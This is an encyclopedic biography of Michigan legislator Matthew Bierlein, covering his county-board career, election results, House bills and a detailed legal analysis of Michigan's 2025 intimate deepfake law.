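# Matthew Bierlein: from Tuscola County commissioner to Michigan legislator

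## How did Matthew Bierlein move from county government to the Legislature?

Matthew Bierlein is a Republican politician from Vassar, a small city in Tuscola County, Michigan. He has represented the 97th District in the Michigan House of Representatives since January 2023. As of December 2026, he is also a senator-elect, having won a state Senate seat on 3 November. His Senate term begins on 1 January 2027. In the House, he was the lead sponsor of the bill that became Michigan's 2025 law against intimate deepfakes, which are realistic altered or computer-generated media that falsely show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show that person in a sexual act. Before he reached the House, he spent six years as a county commissioner and three as an aide to a state senator, and he lost his first race for the Legislature by 168 votes.

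A Michigan county commissioner is an elected member of the board that sets the county's budget and oversees its services. Michigan's 83 counties had 622 commissioners in 2017. Tuscola County's commissioners now serve four-year terms and choose a chair and vice chair from among themselves each year (Drier and Kaufman, 2025, *Tuscola Commissioners to do Reorganization on Monday*). Much of what a county board can do depends on the Legislature in Lansing, which writes the tax rules and approves the state payments that county budgets rely on.

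The Michigan House has 110 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 38, who serve four-year terms that run alongside the governor's. Voters imposed term limits in 1992. According to Ballotpedia's *Michigan State Senate District 26*, the old rule allowed three terms in the House and two in the Senate, or fourteen years in total. In November 2022, on the same day the 97th District first elected Bierlein, voters replaced it with a single limit of twelve years' combined service.

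### Factories, a clinic and the county board

Bierlein went to high school in Vassar and spent about a decade in manufacturing. The Michigan Department of Education's *Legislator Details* lists him as a production manager and engineering technician at Orchid Orthopedic Solutions from 2003 to 2007. He then coordinated inventory and purchasing at Midland Materials Research until 2009. From February 2010 to January 2013, he was a manufacturing engineering technician at Dow Chemical, on assignment from Kelly Engineering. During those years he also earned an associate's degree from Delta College and a bachelor's in organizational management from Spring Arbor University.

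Bierlein left the Dow assignment in January 2013, the month he joined the Tuscola County board. That year he also became co-owner of Renue Physical Therapy, which has clinics in Frankenmuth and Bridgeport. The biography lists the clinic as a continuing business, which has some bearing on his later seat on the House Health Policy Committee.

Sources disagree about how long Bierlein served on the county board. Vote Smart, which compiles profiles of candidates, dates his service from 2012 to 2022. The state biography gives January 2013 to December 2018, which is much more reliable because it fits the rest of his career: he started working for a state senator in January 2019. Vote Smart's 2012 may be the year he was elected. Its end date is harder to explain, and the same profile still lists his Kelly job as "2010-Present", a decade after he left it.

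Bierlein served as the board's vice chair and chaired its finance committee, which involved him closely in the budget, the board's central task. The biography doesn't give years for either post. His work for the association that represents all the county boards is better documented publicly.

The Michigan Association of Counties, a non-partisan group dating from 1898, represents county governments before the Legislature. Commissioners choose its board of directors, which makes the association's decisions on the advice of five committees of commissioners from around the state. Bierlein joined the board in September 2013, nine months into his first term in Tuscola County. The association's announcement, *M.A.C. Board of Directors Welcomes New President; Two New Directors* (2013), also lists three issues that the new president, Shelley Pinkelman, wanted commissioners to press in Lansing, all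 of which affect whether counties can pay for what they have to do. The first was unfunded mandates, the duties that the state gives counties without paying for them. The second was tax capture, by which special districts keep part of the growth in property tax that would otherwise reach the county. The third was the valuation of big-box stores, which determines how much property tax large retailers pay.

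Four years later, at the organisation's September 2017 conference on Mackinac Island, he took the oath as its 110th president and used his first address to call for greater engagement with all 622 commissioners, as the association reported in *Bierlein becomes MAC's 110th president; 3 newcomers elected to MAC Board* (2017). This was more a goal for the association than a position on policy. All three of the top officers that year went on to the Legislature. Ken Borton of Otsego County, the first vice president, is now a Republican member of the House. Veronica Klinefelt of Macomb County, the second vice president, is a Democratic senator, and she and Bierlein will sit in the same chamber from January.

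Stephan Currie, executive director of the Michigan Association of Counties, argued in *MAC releases 2018 legislative priorities, with focus on fiscal reforms in Lansing* (2018) that counties, which rely on property taxes, had not recovered from the Great Recession as the state had, and would not for many years under existing state policy. In March 2018, Bierlein led a group of Michigan county officials around the offices of the state's congressional delegation in Washington during the National Association of Counties' legislative conference. The group also met both of Michigan's US senators, Debbie Stabenow and Gary Peters, at a briefing the state association had arranged (Michigan Association of Counties, 2018).

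In June the association reported some success on revenue sharing, the money the state passes to counties. The governor had proposed a 1% cut. Legislative negotiators settled on $221.4 million for fiscal 2019, $1.3 million more than the year before, according to the association's *Counties to get revenue sharing boost for fourth straight year* (2018). Bierlein probably deserves little of the credit. The increases had begun before his presidency, this one was about half a percent, and Deena Bosworth, the association's director of governmental affairs, was the one following the negotiations. But during that year he saw up close how a county lobby works on a state budget, and he got to know people in most of Michigan's courthouses.

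In 2017–18 he also sat on the board of what the state biography calls the National Association of County Officers, probably the National Association of Counties. The seat seems to have come with the presidency of the Michigan association. When Klinefelt became its president in 2019, the Macomb County Board of Commissioners' *BOC Briefs* (2019) reported that she would join the National Association of Counties' board as part of the role.

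### The 2018 defeat and three years with Kevin Daley

Bierlein first ran for the House in 2018, in District 84, toward the end of his year as association president. He lost the Republican primary on 7 August to Phil Green by 168 votes, or 1.3% of the total. Ballotpedia's *Matthew Bierlein* lists 5,161 votes for Green, 4,993 for Bierlein and 3,121 for Dean Smith. Michigan primaries have no runoff, so Green took the nomination with 38.9%. Green then won the general election with 67% and is still in the House, where he and Bierlein have been colleagues since 2023.

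After losing the primary, Bierlein left the county board at the end of the year and became district director for Kevin Daley, a Republican from Lapeer County who had just won a state Senate seat. He held the job from January 2019 to February 2022. A district director typically runs a legislator's work in the district, dealing with residents who have trouble with a state agency and with local officials, such as county commissioners, who want something from the state government.

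In 2019 Bierlein also joined the board of the McLaren Caro Region Foundation and a state advisory council for Michigan State University's extension and agricultural research programs. His House committees later covered the same two subjects, health and farming.

### District 97

Michigan redraws its legislative districts after each census, and an independent citizens' commission drew the lines first used in the 2022 elections. A new map can give an old district number to quite different territory, so sitting members have to choose a new district to run in, sometimes among voters who have never seen their names on a ballot. The new 97th District included parts of Bay, Genesee, Saginaw and Tuscola counties, including Vassar. Rodney Wakeman, a sitting Republican representative, ran there, as did Bierlein, who had left Daley's office about six months before the primary.

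Ballotpedia names Jason Wentworth, who held District 97 on the old map, as Bierlein's predecessor. Wakeman was an incumbent in that he was already in the House, but he had represented a district with another number, and nobody had yet represented the new 97th. This probably weakened the usual advantage of incumbency, although how much depends on how many of his old constituents lived in the new district.

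Bierlein won the 2 August primary with 8,348 votes (59.3%), ahead of Wakeman with 4,203 (29.8%) and Dean Riley with 1,534 (10.9%). Ballotpedia records $57,341 in contributions to his 2022 campaign, compared with $15,004 for his first attempt in 2018, though it warns that such totals can be incomplete. In November he beat the Democrat Paul Whitney by 28,024 votes (66.6%) to 14,028 (33.4%).

Two years later he had no primary opponent, and he won re-election with 70.4% of the vote, beating the Democrat Mark Putnam by 36,497 votes to 15,378. Turnout was higher, as it is in presidential years, and Bierlein received about 8,500 more votes than in 2022, while the Democratic total rose by about 1,350. Some House districts had changed again by then, because a federal court found in December 2023 that the commission had drawn thirteen Detroit-area House and Senate districts mainly on the basis of race.

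Bierlein spent his first House term in the minority and his second in the majority. In 2023–24 Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, so a first-term Republican could pass very little without their agreement. Republicans won the House in the 2024 election, by 58 seats to 52. The Senate was not up for election that year and stayed Democratic, as CBS News noted in *Will Michigan Democrats maintain control of state Senate in November midterm?* (2026). In 2025–26 Bierlein could therefore expect a hearing for his bills in the House, but each one still needed the approval of the Democratic Senate and the signature of the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer. The deepfake bill became law under this divided government.

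### The race for Daley's seat

Daley had served fourteen years in the Legislature (Gullett, 2026, *Primary Election Overview*), and term limits barred him from running again in 2026. Bierlein announced on 7 January 2026 that he would run for Daley's seat, Senate District 26, giving up the chance of a third House term.

The district covers parts of Genesee, Lapeer, Saginaw and Tuscola counties. Sanilac Broadcasting, in *State Rep. Bierlein announces candidacy for Michigan's 26th District senate seat*, called this "much the same area" as his House district. That is fair as far as the list of counties goes, since only Lapeer is new and only Bay drops out. By population it is less so. The average Michigan senator represents about 265,000 people and the average representative about 92,000, so most of the residents of the Senate district must have lived outside the 97th. Bierlein did have an advantage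 there that a House member would not normally have, because he had spent three years working for the senator he hoped to succeed. (Daley's district had a different number and different lines until the end of 2022.)

The voter guide Branch summarised his platform in *Matthew Bierlein*. He wanted more investment in rural roads, bridges and broadband, better access to health care in rural areas, fewer licensing and regulatory barriers for businesses, and stricter penalties for violent crime and drug trafficking. He also favoured stronger oversight of state agencies and local control over where energy projects go. One would expect a former county commissioner to favour such local control, though plenty of rural Republicans who never sat on a county board do too.

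Bierlein won the five-way Republican primary on 4 August with 14,183 votes (43.0%). Gabriel Lossing, a farmer and veteran, came second with 8,154 (24.7%), followed by Daltson Atwell, a small-business owner, with 5,559 (16.8%), Candice Miller with 3,766 (11.4%) and James Graham with 1,331 (4.0%). WDIV's *2026 Michigan State Senate Primary Election Results* (2026) labels its tally as 59% of precincts, but the label is evidently out of date, because every candidate's total there is within two votes of the final count.

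More than half of the primary voters chose another candidate, and the field of five helped Bierlein, who was the best known. Because there was no runoff in 2026, he did not have to face Lossing again, though his lead of 6,029 votes would have made him the favourite. The lack of a runoff had hurt him in 2018, when it denied him a possible second chance against Green.

In the general election he beat Democrat Brendan J. Johnson by 74,613 votes to 48,470, or 60.6% to 39.4%, according to MIRS, a news service that covers the state capitol. A Republican win was never much in doubt, since Gullett had put the district's Republican base at 55.4% and Daley had taken 62.4% there in 2022.

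Republicans had a bad year in Michigan in 2026, and Bierlein's share of the vote was 1.8 points below Daley's four years earlier. He received about 450 more votes than Daley had, but the Democratic vote rose by nearly 3,900. In Bierlein's old House district, Briar Bearss kept the seat for the Republicans with 62.8%, 3.8 points below Bierlein's result in the previous midterm. Measured against the previous Republican result in each district, Bierlein seems to have done slightly better than his successor, although the opponents were different and a two-point gap is weak evidence.

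Republicans suffered heavier losses elsewhere. District results collected by MIRS give Democrats 23 seats in the new Senate and Republicans 15, compared with 20 and 18 after the 2022 election. Democrats also took back the House majority, winning 63 seats to the Republicans' 47. Jocelyn Benson's win in the governor's race gives Democrats control of the House, Senate and governorship, as Nissen (2026) reported two days after the vote in *Darrin Camilleri elected as Michigan Democratic Senate leader*. Senate Democrats chose Darrin Camilleri to lead them. Roger Hauck will lead the Senate Republicans, including Bierlein, according to CBS News in *Sens. Darrin Quiroz Camilleri, Roger Hauck selected to lead Michigan Senate* (2026).

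Bierlein will therefore be in the minority in his own chamber, as he was when he joined the House in 2023, with the other party also controlling the other chamber and the governorship. He has more time to wait for that to change than he would have had in the House. His four years there count toward the twelve-year cap, leaving him eight years, or two Senate terms. If voters re-elect him in 2030, he can serve until the end of 2034.

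## What has Bierlein worked on in the Michigan House?

For Bierlein's first House term, in 2023–24, his state biography lists him on the Agriculture Committee and the Regulatory Reform Committee, which deals with subjects such as liquor, gambling and occupational licences. Vote Smart also lists him on the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, where members of both chambers review the regulations that state agencies write. Committee members can question witnesses, propose changes to a bill and vote on whether to send it on, but the chair decides which bills get a hearing. Bierlein chaired none of these committees, as the majority Democrats held the chairs.

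In January 2025, with Republicans now in the majority, Bierlein became vice chair of the House Oversight Committee and chair of its Public Health and Food Security Subcommittee. He also joined Oversight's subcommittee on corporate subsidies and a select committee on protecting employees and small businesses. We Vote, a voter-information site, also lists him on the Health Policy Committee, which took up several of his bills.

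The Oversight Committee mostly looks at how state agencies have used the money and powers they already have. On the first day of the session, the House gave it broad power to subpoena state officials (Pluta, 2025, *New rules give Mich. House oversight committee broad subpoena power*). Its six subcommittees did not get that power. Bierlein could pick a subject, hold a hearing and ask an agency for documents, but if the agency refused, he had to persuade the full 17-member committee to compel it.

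Mike Harris, the Republican whip, said subpoenas were a fallback for when officials would not cooperate. Ranjeev Puri, the Democratic leader, accepted the need for accountability but objected to "artificial witch hunts". Democrats still voted for the rules as an opening-day courtesy.

### Missing liquor and the July 2025 subpoenas

On 6 May 2025 Bierlein's subcommittee heard testimony from the Michigan Office of the Auditor General about its audit of the Liquor Control Commission, the state's wholesaler of spirits. In March 2024 the auditors had reported 62,294 bottles missing from three warehouses. The missing stock was worth almost $1 million, about a fifth of the total value in storage, according to The Livingston Post's *How did Liquor Control lose over 62K bottles of booze?* (2024).

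The agency had already given its explanation to a different House committee in June 2024. Kevin Kubacki, a finance director at the department that houses the commission, said that staff shortages and pandemic restrictions had contributed, and explained why nobody had done physical counts at the warehouses. That accounts for how a gap could go unnoticed, but not for where the bottles went. Some may never have been there, since Michigan News Source reported that the auditors had also found accounting failures. By the time Bierlein's panel met, the audit was more than a year old and its main findings were public, so the panel was doing follow-up work. It is hard to point to anything that changed as a result.

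The committee's subpoenas had more visible results, though Bierlein was not the one leading that effort. On 22 July 2025 the full committee, under its chair, Jay DeBoyer, approved demands aimed at three parts of the state government. Solis (2025), in *Michigan House Oversight Committee pursues subpoenas against multiple state departments*, described them:

- Elizabeth Hertel, the state health director, had to testify in September about child protection and about how her department checks eligibility for benefits.
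- The Department of Natural Resources had to hand over documents on its order against feral swine and its killing of Canada geese.
- The attorney general's office had to produce records from two matters in which Republicans suspected conflicts of interest.

Solis's account doesn't mention Bierlein, but he must have voted to summon Hertel, because all 17 members did.

Both departments said the subpoenas were unnecessary. Hertel's spokesperson said she had been happy to testify, and that her department had appeared before House and Senate committees 21 times since January and answered more than 100 requests for information. Natural Resources said its director would have come if invited, but that didn't address the committee's request to the department, which was for documents. Gullett (2025), in *House Committee Authorizes Subpoenas*, reported that an Oversight subcommittee had already asked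 for some of them and was told they would take 150 business days, or about seven months.

DeBoyer later said that both departments were cooperating and that Natural Resources had agreed to an acceptable timetable, according to WHMI's *Dana Nessel Gets Third Subpoena from Mi. House Oversight Committee*. The committee was still in dispute with Attorney General Dana Nessel, a Democrat. DeBoyer said her office had promised documents on its own schedule, with no firm date. In January 2026 Bierlein co-sponsored three bills to restrict which courts the attorney general could use and when the office could intervene in a case. BillSponsor's *Matt Bierlein* lists them as House Bills 5314, 5315 and 5316.

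### Bills from the minority

Bierlein had introduced 33 bills and resolutions by mid-July 2025, according to *Rep. Matt Bierlein (R-97)* on MichiganVotes, which logs the Legislature's bills and roll calls. Ten were bills from 2025, and the other 23 dated from his first term. He introduced another bill that September, bringing the total to at least 34 as of December 2026. At least five of his bills passed the House, and at least four became law: the 4-H licence plate, the intimate deepfake law, a funding measure for county nursing homes and an interstate agreement on physical therapists.

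Most of Bierlein's 2023 bills did not advance, but they suggest what he would do with more votes. House Bill 4372 would have created an ombudsman to take people's complaints about their claims with the unemployment insurance agency. The office would have been part of the Legislature, so the ombudsman would not have had to investigate their own employer. An obvious objection is that legislators' staff already do much of this work. Bierlein helped residents during the pandemic as a member of Kevin Daley's district staff, and that experience may have led to the bill.

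He continued to seek changes at the unemployment agency. In June 2024 he offered an amendment to a bill raising unemployment benefits, but the House didn't adopt it or his amendments to two departmental budgets that spring, according to MichiganVotes. Later that year his name was on a bill requiring the agency to get the Legislature's approval before taking certain actions, and on another to prohibit noncitizens from registering and voting, according to Open States.

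House Bill 4498 was more contentious. It would have required people to give the other side notice and a chance to comply before suing under Michigan's disability rights law. A small shop with a slightly steep ramp could then spend its money on fixing the ramp instead of on legal fees. But a business could also ignore the law at no extra cost until someone complained, and a disabled customer who couldn't get in would have to start the process and then wait. Much depends on how long the business gets and whether a partial repair counts as compliance.

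Bierlein's House Bill 4582 would have had public-sector unions represent only the employees who voted for or authorised them. Normally, a union that wins majority support in a public workplace bargains for everyone in it, including people who voted against it or pay no dues. The change has some appeal for both employees and unions, because employees could decline a representative they never chose and unions could stop spending money on people who don't pay. But unions have mostly preferred to represent everyone, because their bargaining power comes from speaking for the whole workforce. Under the bill, an employer could offer non-members slightly better terms until few members were left. It could also end up running two sets of pay and grievance rules for people doing the same job.

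Bierlein wanted House Bill 4680 to stop local governments from excluding commercial weddings and similar events from agricultural zones. Hosting weddings in a barn can bring in money in a year when the crop doesn't, but the neighbours get the traffic and music and lose the protection of the zoning. MichiganVotes shows no action on any of these four bills after they were introduced in April and May 2023.

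The bill that did become law created a 4-H fundraising licence plate. Drivers who choose the plate pay extra, and the money goes to 4-H, a youth programme that Michigan State University runs through its extension service. Bierlein knew the service well, having chaired a Friends of Extension committee in 2022. He introduced House Bill 5058 on 27 September 2023, and the House passed it 105–4 six weeks later. The Senate passed a substitute 38–0 in June 2024. The House concurred two days later, and Governor Whitmer signed the bill on 23 July as Public Act 90 of 2024. The majority generally lets first-term minority members pass only small bills like this one, which cost other drivers nothing.

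### Physical therapists and county nursing homes

In 2025 he turned mostly to health care, and his bills began to advance. The bill with the longest history concerns the Physical Therapy Licensure Compact, an agreement that states join by passing the same text into law. A therapist licensed in one member state can get permission to practise in another without repeating the full licensing process. Therapists must follow the rules of the state where the treatment takes place, and that state can investigate complaints and impose discipline. The Senate Fiscal Agency's *Physical Therapy Licensure Compact* (2025) counted 38 other states and the District of Columbia as members.

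The idea did not start with Bierlein. John Fitzgerald, a Democrat, led a compact bill in 2023, and Bierlein was one of 25 co-sponsors, as MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 4504* shows. In 2025, with Republicans running the House, the two swapped places. Bierlein led House Bill 4101 and Fitzgerald signed on behind him, as did nine other Democrats and six Republicans. (One of the six was Phil Green, who had beaten Bierlein in the 2018 primary.)

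The House passed the bill 103–2 in May 2025, and the Senate passed its own version 32–0 on 9 September. The bill then sat in the House for almost ten months before members concurred 106–2 on 3 July 2026. Whitmer signed it on 22 July as Public Act 42 of 2026, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4101 / 2026 Public Act 42*. Given these margins, a lack of votes can't have caused the delay.

Joining also required changes to Michigan's own licensing rules. Bierlein sponsored a second bill to make them, House Bill 4380, which the House passed by the same 103–2 vote. The Legislature enacted the Senate's equivalent instead (MichiganVotes, *2025 Senate Bill 501 / 2026 Public Act 40*), so both policies became law, but only one through his own bill.

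Supporters expect the compact to ease shortages, especially in rural areas and near state borders, and to help military spouses who move often. In Michigan House Democrats' *Governor Signs Bipartisan Occupational and Physical Therapy Compacts into Law* (2026), Bierlein called it "a common-sense step forward" and said he would keep working to remove barriers for qualified professionals. Michigan gives up some control, since it now accepts therapists whom other states have vetted and answers to an interstate commission on how the system runs. The state can leave the compact only by repealing the law.

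The compact also gives the two clinics that Bierlein co-owns more people to hire from, as it does every other clinic in Michigan, including competitors. The proposal's Democratic origins and the near-unanimous votes make it hard to see this as a favour to himself. Still, the overlap between his legislation and his business is worth noting because it recurs. In October 2023 he sponsored a resolution declaring Physical Therapy Month, and in September 2025 he introduced House Bill 4923, which would drop the exam on state law that physical therapists, occupational therapists and optometrists take for a licence. That bill had five co-sponsors, all Republicans, and went to the Health Policy Committee, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4923*. It would remove a cost for applicants, but also the only test of whether newcomers know Michigan's rules, which arguably matters more once therapists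 can arrive from 38 other states.

House Bill 4726 reflects his county background most clearly. Some Michigan counties own nursing homes, known as county medical care facilities, and make payments to the state for the Medicaid residents in them. The state uses the payments to draw federal Medicaid money, which goes back to the counties under a formula. The arrangement was due to expire on 31 December 2025. Bierlein's bill extended it to the end of 2030, or until a new system replaces it.

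He told the Insurance Committee that the system had given these homes steady funding since the 1980s, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Sunset Extension for County Maintenance of Effort Reimburement* (2025). Without the extension, counties that own homes could have owed the state about $800,000 on top of the $6.6 million already in its budget. The state's health department supported the bill even though the state would have received that money. The Michigan Association of Counties, which Bierlein once led, also supported it. One of his three co-sponsors, Ken Borton, had been his first vice president at the association.

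The House passed House Bill 4726 by 97–3 on 6 November. On 18 December the Senate pulled it out of committee and passed it 35–0, and Whitmer signed it on 23 December, eight days before the deadline (MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4726 / Public Act 45*). The bill was a routine extension of a system that legislators had already extended several times. As a former county finance chair, Bierlein would probably have noticed that it was needed.

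His other 2025 bills had not reached a floor vote by mid-July that year. House Bill 4277 would remove questions about mental health from applications for health licences, on the theory that doctors and nurses avoid treatment if they may have to report it to a licensing board. House Bill 4533 dealt with sentencing guidelines for assaults on health workers. Other bills covered temporary guardians and a tax credit for volunteers, and one would add a restriction on who may advertise as a dental specialist. Any bill that has not cleared both chambers when the session ends this month will expire.

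### Priorities and votes

We Vote summarises Bierlein's priorities as less red tape, lower taxes, more openness in state government and support for small businesses. On openness, he introduced House Bill 4019 in January 2025, which would give every income tax filer a single-page report on state revenue each year. The bill went to the Finance Committee and had not had a vote by December 2025, according to Open States, even though his party controlled the committee.

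Planet Detroit, an environmental news outlet, selected thirteen House votes from 2025–26, and Bierlein voted yes on twelve. Several fit the promise to cut red tape. He voted to limit how often the state can send a permit application back for revision, to loosen permit rules for discharging wastewater into the ground, and to narrow the definition of a wetland so the state protects fewer of them. The wetlands bill passed 57–51. He also voted to make the state average factory emissions over the longest period federal law allows, which hides short spikes. Business groups supported that change, and the state's environmental agency opposed it.

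In two votes, however, Bierlein supported higher fees or new regulation. In October 2025 he voted for higher environmental permit fees, which passed 104–5. On 22 September 2026 he voted for Senate Bill 947, which passed 96–7 and sets new safety rules for dams on inland lakes in response to the two dam failures that flooded Midland in 2020. Jackson (2026), in *House lawmakers consider several items during wind down to general election*, described that week's House business as a mix of final priorities and possible longshots in the Democratic Senate, but the dam bill had come from the Senate and was not one of the longshots. These votes show that he will accept regulation and fees when there is a concrete reason for them, but they were easy votes. At most seven House Republicans opposed the dam bill, and on the closely divided bills in the list he was always on the winning side with his party.

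The parties differed most on energy. Bierlein voted to repeal the 2023 requirement that utilities reach 100% clean electricity by 2040, and for a bill requiring utilities to pass a tax saving on to residential customers. Consumers Energy's political committee gave his Senate campaign $2,000, but the donation doesn't seem to have influenced his vote on the tax bill. He also supported House Bill 4028, which would end the state's power to approve large solar, wind and battery projects that local governments have rejected. Michigan LCV's *Rep. Matt Bierlein's environmental voting record*, a scorecard from a conservation group, labels that effort the "Elimination of Large-Scale Clean Energy Siting". The bill itself would only move the decision to local governments, so the label is accurate only if townships would mostly refuse. Some would, and a handful of refusals could make the 2040 target harder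 to reach.

Bierlein argues for the bill on the basis of local control, which was also part of his Senate platform. He doesn't apply that principle consistently. In December 2025 he voted for House Bill 4486, which bars cities, townships and counties from banning natural gas in new buildings, and his own wedding bill would also have overruled local zoning boards. Property rights don't explain the difference either, because House Bill 4028 could prevent a farmer from leasing fields to a solar company.

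## How did Bierlein's law against intimate deepfakes pass, and what does it do?

Bierlein and Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing, needed two attempts to pass the law. In 2024, when Democrats ran the House, Tsernoglou introduced the main bill, House Bill 5569. It would have made intimate deepfakes a crime and let the people shown in them sue. Bierlein co-sponsored it and introduced a companion, House Bill 5570, to add the new felony to Michigan's sentencing guidelines, which classify felonies and help judges set sentences.

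Michigan Public's *Bills to criminalize sexually explicit AI images passed out of committee* (2024) traced the bills to political deepfakes, which Michigan had regulated a few months earlier. The state's 2023 laws require a disclaimer on political ads made with AI and restrict deceptive deepfakes of candidates shortly before an election. The new bills addressed sexual deepfakes. When the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5569* (2024) was introduced in March, its title mentioned only sharing them, but by June the bill also covered making them.

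The House passed both bills 108–2 on 12 June 2024, but they sat in a Senate committee for the next six months. Soon after 1 a.m. on 20 December, in what was probably the Senate's last voting session of the year, Democratic leaders pulled dozens of bills out of committee, according to WDET's *Michigan Senate eeks out last bills of year in late night session* (2024). That day, both deepfake bills reached third reading, the stage just before a final vote. Open States' *HB 5569* (2024) lists no later action.

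The House had already gone home because too few members had turned up, which killed many bills that still needed its approval. These two bills needed only a Senate vote to reach the governor, because the House had passed them and the Senate hadn't amended them. Stephanie Chang, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, later said the Senate had "every intention" of taking them up, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan lawmakers* (2025). The Senate may have run out of time, with so many bills on the floor that night.

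### The second attempt

When the two legislators tried again on 30 January 2025, they swapped roles. Bierlein led the main bill, now House Bill 4047, and Tsernoglou took the sentencing guidelines in House Bill 4048. Neither seems to have explained the swap publicly, but the obvious reason is that a Republican sponsor would help the main bill in a House that Republicans now controlled. Bierlein and John Fitzgerald made the same swap that year on the physical therapy compact. Democrats still made up 30 of the 34 co-sponsors of House Bill 4047.

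The House passed both bills 104–1 on 24 April. Five members were absent, and the only no vote came from Steve Carra, a Republican from Three Rivers, as MIRS reported in *AI, Deepfake Porn Banned Under House-Passed Bills* (2025). The Senate passed them 32–0 on 13 August, but it had rewritten the main bill, so the House had to vote on that bill again.

The House's version protected internet services, phone companies and broadband providers from liability for carrying other people's content. The Senate's substitute made one substantive change, extending that protection to the developers and providers of technology used to make deepfakes. To qualify, they must not design, market or deploy the technology for making or spreading intimate deepfakes without consent, and their terms of service must prohibit explicit deepfakes.

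Jason Morgan, a Democratic co-sponsor, tried to remove the new exemption when the bill returned to the House on 19 August. His amendment failed on a voice vote, and the House concurred 97–5, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4047 / Public Act 11* (2025). The four additional no votes may reflect the same objection, but the tally doesn't include members' reasons.

The bills became Public Acts 11 and 12 of 2025 when Governor Whitmer signed them on 26 August, and the main one took effect that day. Michigan was the 48th state to have such a law, by the count in 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, though Tsernoglou had told the House in June 2024 that the state would "continue to lead the nation" in addressing misuses of AI.

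### What the Act prohibits

The *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025), the official name of Public Act 11, does not mention artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it shows the real person's speech or conduct, and its production must depend substantially on "technical means" rather than on an impersonator. The definition could therefore cover a skilful edit made in ordinary photo software, but not an obvious cartoon.

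The Act covers only intimate deepfakes, and it counts the genitals, the anus and, for women, the nipple as intimate parts. The person depicted must also be identifiable from the deepfake itself or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name or a social media account.

The Act may not cover a fake that identifies someone only through accompanying information, such as a name. It defines a "depicted individual" as someone identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic. The 2024 bill's definition also allowed identification from accompanying information, but the final Act moved that idea to a separate rule on personal information. If someone put a woman's name on a fake nude that didn't look like her, a defence lawyer could argue that she wasn't a depicted individual. The counterargument would be that this reading leaves the separate rule with almost no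 effect.

To convict someone, prosecutors must prove that the person intentionally made or shared the deepfake and knew, or reasonably should have known, that it would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. They don't have to prove that the harm happened. This knowledge requirement is easier to meet than the one in the 2024 bill, which required knowledge or "reckless disregard", according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2024). Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one is aware of, while under the 2025 wording it can be enough that a sensible person would have seen the risk.

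Consent counts as a defence only if the person signed a plain-language agreement with a general description of the deepfake. In 2024 Carra said it was wrong to take away the defence of verbal consent. He also objected to the size of the fines, as Michigan Public's *Deep fake sexual images bills pass Michigan House* reported. The bill at that time would have let a court make a defendant pay the victim a civil fine of up to $100,000. The 2025 Act dropped that fine but kept the consent rule. Carra's 2025 amendment would have made any consent a defence, and the House rejected it on a voice vote.

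Carra had a point about couples, who don't usually sign agreements. But after a break-up, a claim of verbal consent is easy to make and hard to disprove. A defendant with only verbal consent might still have some protection, because he could argue that he had no reason to expect the image to harm someone who had asked for it. The Act doesn't settle whether that argument would work.

The law makes exceptions for lawful criminal investigations, reports of unlawful conduct, medical or mental health treatment, and legal proceedings. It also makes an exception for matters of public interest, which is stricter in a lawsuit than in a prosecution. For example, a news outlet that showed an intimate deepfake of a politician to expose a blackmail attempt could avoid criminal liability by showing that doing so served a lawful public purpose. To defend a lawsuit, the outlet would also have to show that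 it had clearly labelled the image as fake and tried in good faith to stop it from spreading further.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The basic offence is a misdemeanour, with up to one year in jail, a fine of up to $3,000, or both. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, if any of the following is true:

- The person depicted loses money because of the deepfake.
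- The offender intends to profit from spreading it.
- The offender runs a website, app or online service for making or spreading it.
- The offender posts it on a website.
- The offender intends to harass, extort, threaten or harm the person depicted.
- The offender already has a conviction under the Act.

Under Bierlein's law, a first offence is a felony if the offender posts the deepfake on a website or intends to hurt someone with it. The misdemeanour mostly covers people who keep the image to themselves or send it privately without meaning any harm. News From The States' *Whitmer approves ban on non-consensual deep fake pornography* (2025) makes the law sound much milder than it is by reporting that first-time offenders face a misdemeanour and repeat offenders a felony.

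Suppose a man uses an image generator to turn a colleague's social media photo into a realistic nude without her consent, then texts it to two friends as a joke. Both he and the colleague are adults. Her face identifies her, the picture shows her intimate parts, and sending it to even one other person counts as dissemination. Even if he says he meant no harm, a jury could find that he should have known it would humiliate her and convict him of the misdemeanour.

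A prosecutor might still charge the felony. The Act defines "harass" to include anything that would seriously affect a reasonable person's privacy, and intent to do that is easier to prove than malice. The offense would also be a felony if the colleague lost pay because of the picture.

If a court convicts him of the misdemeanour and he later does the same thing to someone else, the new offence is a felony, even if he again texts only two friends and makes no money from it. This rule applies only if he already has a conviction, so making two pictures before anyone has prosecuted him isn't enough.

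Public Act 12 puts the felony in Class F of the sentencing guidelines. A 2015 Michigan Supreme Court decision made the guidelines advisory for judges, according to a Senate staff analysis, *Protect. from Intimate Deepfake Act; Enact* (2025).

The colleague can also sue, whether or not anyone prosecutes. She can file in her own county and ask the court to let her use a pseudonym. If she wins, she can recover her financial losses, damages for humiliation and mental anguish, any profit he made, and her legal costs. The court can order him to stop, and if he disobeys, it can make him pay her up to $1,000 a day. Her right to sue begins when she discovers the deepfake, which may not happen for months.

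### Bierlein's reasons and the sextortion figures

At the House hearing in March 2025, Bierlein said AI was continuing to "outpace our legal system" (Michigan Advance's *Michigan lawmakers consider bills to ban deepfake pornography*, 2025). In the April floor debate, he said deepfakes were "not harmless pranks" and didn't only affect celebrities. In June, he told senators he had heard from families and young people in his district directly affected by deepfakes. In August, he said the problem was especially bad in schools, where young people already live with a digital record of "every mistake" and now face false ones too (Michigan Public's *Bills to ban creating sexual deepfakes of real people*).

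The argument about schools doesn't quite fit what the sponsors said in 2024. Bridge Michigan's *'Deepfake' pornography ban passes Michigan House with bipartisan support* reported them saying that their bills focused on adults because child pornography laws already covered minors. But the Act has no age limit, and someone representing the victim can sue, so parents could presumably use it on behalf of a child.

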